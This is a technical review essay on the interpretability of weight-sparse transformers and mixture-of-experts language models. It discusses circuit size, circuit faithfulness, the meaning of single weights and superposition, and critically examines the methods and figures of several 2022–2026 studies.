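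Weight sparsity limits the number of connections, which can favour features that line up with coordinates, even in the residual stream, where no activation function acts. For five neurons to read a feature from the residual stream, they need five weights if the feature lies along one coordinate, but 50 if it is spread over ten. A dense model has all these weights anyway, but in a sparse model the extra weights leave fewer for other uses.

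Each of the team's 20 test tasks is a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, which requires remembering whether the variable is a set or a string. For each task, the team trained a mask to switch off as many neurons, attention channels and residual stream connections as possible by fixing each at its average value. The loss on the task had to stay at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

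The connections between the remaining parts form a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Removing a circuit but keeping the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the circuit's task.

### Why widening helps

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

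The improvement in predictions is expected if training works well, because a wider model can do everything a narrower one can by leaving its extra neurons unconnected. A wider model also has more possible positions for its nonzero weights. Describing the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions, and about 8.1 million bits if there are 100 million. The positions can thus store information in addition to the weights' values. In Adler and Shavit's lower bound, the number of features a network can compute depends on how many bits its weights can hold, so a wider sparse network could compute more features with the same number of nonzero weights.

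Circuits become simpler because each neuron has fewer connections. If a matrix has 40,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has an average of 40 when there are 1,000 neurons and 20 when there are 2,000. A neuron with 20 connections has fewer ways to combine unrelated features, and the model has more neurons to represent those features separately.

Gao and colleagues widened both the residual stream and the MLP layers, so their experiment does not show which width matters more. But it does separate the effect of width from the effect of the number of nonzero weights, which the Pythia comparisons could not do.

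### Closing a string

The smallest circuit that the team describes in full closes Python strings with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and includes two MLP neurons in the first layer.

One neuron responds to double marks and the other to single marks, according to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, who later examined the same neurons. Let D and S be their values. In a simplified version of the circuit, the two neurons write

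detector = D + S

type = D − S

to two coordinates of the residual stream. An opening double mark gives a detector value of 1 and a type of 1. An opening single mark gives a detector value of 1 and a type of −1. Both are 0 at other tokens.

In a later layer, an attention head has to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end of the string. Attention scores each earlier token by multiplying a number from that token, the key, by a number from the current token, the query. It then averages a third number from each earlier token, the value, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. Here the key comes from the detector, the value comes from the type, and the query is nearly constant.

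Suppose the query is 8 and there are 50 earlier tokens, one of which is an opening mark. The mark's score is 8 and the others score 0, so its share of the average is exp(8) / (exp(8) + 49), or 98%. The head outputs about 0.98 after a double mark and −0.98 after a single one. The model predicts a double mark if the output is positive and a single one if it is negative.

The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have discovered the mechanism by reading the weights, without knowing the task. Their other circuits were harder to isolate. For example, the main parts of a circuit that decides whether to close a nested list have 283 connections.

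The nested-list circuit led to a successful prediction. It estimates nesting depth by averaging how often a bracket opens over the text so far. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, while one gives 0.05. But two in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this error, and so did dense models with similar abilities. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the team had not fitted the circuit to these inputs.

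### Circuits that misrepresent the model

A circuit can also perform a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that weight sparsity gives smaller circuits. On one of the three tasks, however, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller.

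Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The method can therefore assemble a working mechanism from parts that the model uses for something else.

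Some nodes also changed their role. One distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Since the two always had different genders in the pruning examples, a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits learned this wrong rule and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

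Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the values in the residual stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges what is left. A few nodes that had little influence in the full model can therefore determine the output of the pruned one. When Drori kept the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger.

Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. These failures may therefore be less common with the original method. Gao and colleagues also checked three circuits by hand. Since they pruned dense and sparse models in the same way, a flaw in pruning doesn't by itself explain the 16-fold difference. Nobody has yet shown that the difference remains with a method that finds only mechanisms the full model uses. Drori proposes this as the next test.

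### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one weight at a time, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short computer functions to describe those places, using conditions such as "the current token is a number".

To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the description was true. Suppose the description is "numbers", and the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. If restoring the weight only at numbers lowers the loss to 2.3401, the description accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also restored the weight only where the description was false, which should recover very little of the effect. A description passed if it was true of no more than half the text, and if restoring the weight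 recovered at least 75% of the effect where the description was true and at most 25% where it was false. The weight counted as interpretable only if the description also worked reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Training text | Share of nonzero MLP weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | Short stories | 9.6% |
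| Drori, dense | Short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Varied text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the clearest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has a far higher share of interpretable weights, but only about 2% of its weights are nonzero. If the samples are representative, the dense model has roughly eight times as many interpretable weights in total, and the sparse model's share is higher because it has far fewer uninterpretable ones.

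The figures could underestimate how much can be understood, because the functions could only refer to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98, below the pass mark of 0.75, when the function could use only the current token. It scored 0.83 when the function could also use the previous eight tokens. The figures could also overestimate how much is understood, because someone can know when a weight matters without knowing what it does.

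The study also shows that a neuron that appears to have one meaning can have inputs with different meanings. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. They could reflect parts of a single "number" feature or separate features that share a neuron. Neurons that seem to split in larger models are similarly ambiguous. Sparse weights make this ambiguity easier to see but do not resolve it.

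### Sparse weights and sparse activations

Besides reducing connection density, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest quarter of the values to zero at many points in the network, including after the MLP activation function. Limiting the values this way improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size up to a point, but stronger limits made it worse. Weight sparsity also seemed to concentrate activations on fewer coordinates of the residual stream, so weight sparsity and activation sparsity are hard to separate in these models.

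Korznikov and colleagues restrict only the number of active neurons in their story models and leave the weights dense. The neurons still became much easier to describe, so sparse weights are not necessary for that. The circuits were also small. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to give the original prediction at least 95% of its probability, with a median of 12. But each of these circuits explains a single prediction, while those of Gao and colleagues have to work across a whole task.

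Small groups of neurons can be informative even without either restriction, as Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The main argument for sparse weights is therefore that they let researchers trace the connections between neurons.

In the sparse models' circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over a few nodes that also served other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models were still too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of neurons, whereas sparse autoencoders can have millions.

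Testing much wider models would take a lot of computation, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models with similar abilities, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. Some chips can run faster when two in every four weights are zero, and in Kong and colleagues' tests, a split network restricted to this pattern did almost as well as one with unrestricted splits (61.7% against 61.9%). But this pattern makes only half of the weights zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest transformers.

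Because of this drawback, and the difficulty of keeping larger sparse models interpretable, researchers are also looking for sparse descriptions of existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its internal values and those of a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead breaks a dense model's weight matrices into sparse factors, which avoids training a second model.

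## Mixture-of-experts layers

Scattered zeros save a graphics processor little work, but skipping a whole block of neurons saves a lot. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's single MLP layer with N smaller ones, the experts, and a router that scores every expert for the current token. Only the a experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

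Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight that comes from the router's score and is zero for every expert that does not run. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each in every layer and runs eight of them per token. A layer has 65,536 neurons but computes only 8,192 of them for each token. Its routing sparsity, the fraction a/N of experts that run, is 0.125, and a smaller fraction means sparser routing.

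### Why routing might make dedicated neurons affordable

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. Suppose one neuron serves both "French" and "about chess", each present in 1% of tokens and never together. An ordinary layer computes every neuron on every token, so replacing this neuron with two dedicated ones doubles the compute. If neurons use compute only when active, the shared neuron uses 2% as much as a neuron that is always active, and the two dedicated ones use 1% each. The total is the same, and the dedicated neurons avoid interference between the two features.

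Mixture-of-experts layers save compute on only some inactive neurons, because the router switches whole experts on and off. Every neuron in a running expert takes the same compute whether it fires or not, so features used on the same tokens must still fit into that expert's limited number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it was probably too optimistic to assume that only active neurons take compute, and said it was unclear how far one could take the idea.

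### A toy model with a router

Chaudhari and colleagues added a router to the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, so that each expert is a small autoencoder of its own. They compared four networks on 100 equally important features:

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 (one network) | all | 1 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
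| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |

Every network had 20 dimensions in total, and so about the same number of parameters. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as experts were added. The networks with experts mostly stayed near one feature per dimension, the most a layer can store without overlap. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

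Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser routing reduces superposition. But the active fraction hardly varies among the three networks with experts, so comparing them shows the effect of dividing a layer into more experts, not of sparser routing. The result also concerns only interference between features, because they do not use "monosemantic" to mean that each neuron is dedicated to one feature.

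The measure itself is also ambiguous. It is

(1/a) Σₑ pₑ |Wᵉ|² / m

where |Wᵉ|² is the total squared length of the feature directions in expert e, m is the number of dimensions per expert and a is the number of active experts. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e runs and as its average weight in the output. The probabilities add up to a, but the weights add up to 1. If the team used the weights, dividing by a made the figures for 10 and 20 experts two and five times too low, which could produce the downward trend by itself. With one active expert the two definitions agree, so the difference between the dense network and the one with four experts is safe.

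That difference arises because features in different experts cannot interfere. But each input gets only four or five dimensions instead of 20, which would explain the higher loss. The 2022 prediction was about having more neurons for the same computation. The networks with experts here have no extra dimensions and do less computation, so the comparison does not quite test that prediction.

A second experiment used two or three features and added experts while keeping the number of active dimensions fixed, with one expert active at a time. The dense networks showed the same sharp boundaries as the original phase diagram. With more experts, the transitions became gradual, and one expert usually kept the most important feature free of overlap. Routing becomes sparser in this experiment as experts are added, but each expert also adds parameters, so the extra capacity could be responsible for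 these changes.

Even with a router, most features in these networks overlap. One experiment used 100 networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, trained on 100 features. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no features free of substantial overlap, and most of the others had one or two. In total, the experts stored about 700 features without substantial overlap in 10,000 dimensions.

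### Probing twelve language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the effect in trained language models. They used k-sparse probes, with k from 1 to 64, on six dense models and six mixture-of-experts models. The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), code and simple properties of text, such as being in all capitals. For each concept and each k, they trained a probe on every layer of the dense models and on every expert in every layer of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best probe.

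The models with experts did better in all four categories. The gap was largest at k = 1, where a single neuron in the best expert often did nearly as well as 64. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with a similar number of total parameters and about seven times as many active parameters. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that they become more monosemantic as routing gets sparser.

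This conclusion depends on choosing the best of many probes, and the number of probes differs greatly between models. Their list of layers, experts and widths is enough to work it out:

| Model | Active fraction | Neurons searched | Probes competing for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 0.35 million | 32 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1.0 million | 1,024 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 3.7 million | 256 |
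| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 4.7 million | 6,144 |

OLMoE had 32 times as many probes as OLMo-7B, and Qwen3 had 24 times as many as Mixtral, so the model with sparser routing had more probes in both comparisons. Matching the total number of parameters doesn't remove this imbalance, because OLMoE still has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B.

Part of this advantage may be real, as with the larger Pythia models, but it would apply only to the best neuron, while the claim is about neurons in general.

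Another part could be luck, because the best expert probe is chosen from more candidates, each tested on fewer tokens. Each concept had 5,000 example tokens, of which 1,250 were for testing. A dense layer is tested on all 1,250, while the average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of them, or about 156. If every probe had a true accuracy of 85% and their errors were independent, the best of 32 dense probes would score about 87% and the best of 1,024 expert probes about 94%. Choosing the best probe on separate data would prevent this, but Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set.

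### What the router has already done

The probes for an expert also use only the tokens that the router sent to it. Herbst and colleagues chose this design to measure what the expert represents within its own share of the data, and they acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. This filtering can affect the scores.

Unbalanced examples could inflate an expert's probe scores. The 5,000 tokens are half positive and half negative, but the share routed to each expert may not be, and Herbst and colleagues mention no rebalancing in their description of the method. Suppose an expert that handles LaTeX receives 500 tokens, of which 450 are examples of the concept. A probe that always predicts "yes" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95 whichever neuron it reads. On balanced data, the same probe would score 0.67. An imbalance like this would also produce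 near-perfect scores at k = 1 that barely improve with more neurons, which Herbst and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated neurons.

The filter also excludes tokens that never reach the expert, so the score doesn't count the cases the expert misses. If the router sends a fifth of all nouns to one expert, a neuron there could separate those nouns perfectly from the other words the expert receives and get an F1 of 1. Over the whole text, the same neuron would have a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33 as a noun detector. A neuron in a dense layer is scored on all the nouns.

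None of the published controls addresses these problems. Herbst and colleagues match models by active parameters, use the OLMo family to check total parameters, and show that the result holds across concept categories. They do not equalise the number of neurons or probes, and no published reply appears to address this. A fairer test, possible with the same models, would use an equal number of candidate neurons from each model, select the best one on separate data, and score it on all tokens, counting it as zero whenever its expert does not run.

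Experts may still have more dedicated neurons, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The phrase test on Gemma models also suggests this, but it shares one of the experiment's weaknesses, because the Gemma model with experts also has many more neurons to choose from.

### Dense and routed models with the same training

Comparing released models leaves many differences uncontrolled. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same 10 billion tokens of science text and code. All had 19 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The dense models had 455 neurons per MLP layer. The standard mixture-of-experts models had 768 experts of eight neurons each and ran 38 of them (5%). They used about 3% more computation than the dense models and reached a lower loss (2.22 against 2.45).

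The team rated the coordinates of each layer's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. For each coordinate, a language model wrote a description based on 20 passages on which the coordinate was strongly active, then judged how well the description fitted 20 other passages. The score is 0 if the description does no better than another coordinate's description, and 1 if it fits perfectly. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard mixture of experts scored 0.268.

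Very sparse routing therefore made these coordinates harder to describe. One likely reason is that the experts all write to the same 768 coordinates, so each coordinate mixes contributions from many experts. The team's design gives each expert one output coordinate that no other expert in the layer can write to. It scored 0.523, and its loss was slightly lower than the dense model's.

A small artificial task separates routing from writing more clearly. Each input came from one of 32 hidden causes, and the network had to predict a second set of bits produced by the same cause. In the standard mixture of experts, knowing which experts ran gave about 3.0 of the 3.5 nats of information needed to identify the cause (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Yet the output coordinates still mixed more causes than in the design with separate outputs, so accurate routing does not by itself keep features apart in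 the residual stream.

These scores do not contradict the 2022 prediction, which is about the neurons inside the experts. Rating those neurons in the same models would test the prediction much more directly than the probing study did, because the models were trained on the same data and use nearly the same amount of computation.

### Whole experts as units

If the router sends related tokens to the same expert, the expert might have a single meaning even if its neurons do not. *The Expert Strikes Back* also argues this. A language model described each of several hundred experts from 20 passages in which that expert added a lot to the residual stream. A second model then used each description to distinguish ten more such passages from ten that belonged to other experts. Its F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another completes the rules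 of role-playing games.

All the expert's passages came from its 40 strongest activations among two million tokens, so this method, like the SoLU ratings, leaves out weaker activations. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what makes the router choose an expert and reached a different conclusion. For each expert in one layer of OLMoE and one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted its selection. They then grouped all the features into about 50 topics by their descriptions. An expert's 20 features covered about 11 topics, compared with the one topic expected if the expert had a single coherent subject and about 17 for a random set of 20 features.

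Lasy and colleagues explain this in terms of superposition. They argue that unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere least when they share an expert. If so, the router gives each expert features that can share neurons with the least interference, which counts against the 2022 prediction. However, their method assigns each feature to at most one expert, which may make the lists look more varied than the experts are.

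Experts that serve several domains can still contain neurons specialised for one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by how much they contribute to the output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or mathematics. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Many of these neurons were in experts that also served other domains. However, a neuron that matters mainly for medicine may respond to dozens of medical features. The study also had no dense model for comparison, so it does not show that routing caused the specialisation.

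Using more, smaller experts might bring each one closer to representing a single feature. In image classifiers, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that removing one expert affected fewer classes as the number of experts grew. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, propose a larger unit of analysis, the sequence of top-ranked experts that a token passes through, one per layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it followed the same path through nine layers. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion such paths, so tokens that share one should be very similar even if every expert on it is polysemantic.

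### Two designs meant to be interpretable

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, an architecture designed to make neurons inside the experts more specialised. A mixture of experts is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which most neurons are off. MoE-X switches off more of them by using ReLU instead of GELU in the experts and by routing inputs preferentially to experts in which few neurons are likely to fire. The router estimates how many will fire from the mean and spread of each expert's weights, so it does not have to run the experts first.

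The team trained eight-layer models on written records of chess games, where the position on the board provides known features. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each board property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
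| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from using experts, and most of the further gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The special router adds little. Oddly, ReLU helped the experts but not the dense model, and the paper doesn't explain why.

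The models have the same number of active parameters, but the standard mixture and MoE-X have 16,384 neurons in the layer, while the dense models have 4,096. Since coverage again takes the best neuron for each property, some of the difference could come from having more neurons to choose from. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, above every model in the table. The two experiments may not be fully comparable, but width alone can raise this score a lot.

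The test on ordinary text avoids this problem because Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random instead of choosing the best. A language model predicted from a short description whether a passage activated a neuron, and the passages covered the whole range of activation strengths. The small MoE-X model did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and a larger version did better. The small version also had a lower perplexity on web text than a GPT-2 model trained on the same data (19.4 against 22.8), but it had more active parameters (180 million against 124 million). This test is the better evidence that experts can contain neurons with clear meanings, although MoE-X differs from standard mixture-of-experts models in using ReLU experts and a special router.

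Monet, by Park and colleagues, instead makes the experts themselves the units of meaning. It has a very large number of small experts, so one can edit what the model knows by controlling which experts are active. Scoring each expert separately would take a lot of computation, so the router scores the entries in two short lists and combines the scores. With 500 entries in each list, for example, 1,000 scores are enough to choose among 250,000 experts.

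On chess, both versions of Monet scored below the dense GELU model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the combined scores used to select experts, because two experts that share an entry cannot be selected independently. However, their test rates neurons, while Monet aims for meaningful experts, and they were comparing Monet with their own design. Monet's low test scores are a reason to doubt that many small experts automatically produce dedicated neurons, but they are weak evidence about whether its experts have single meanings.
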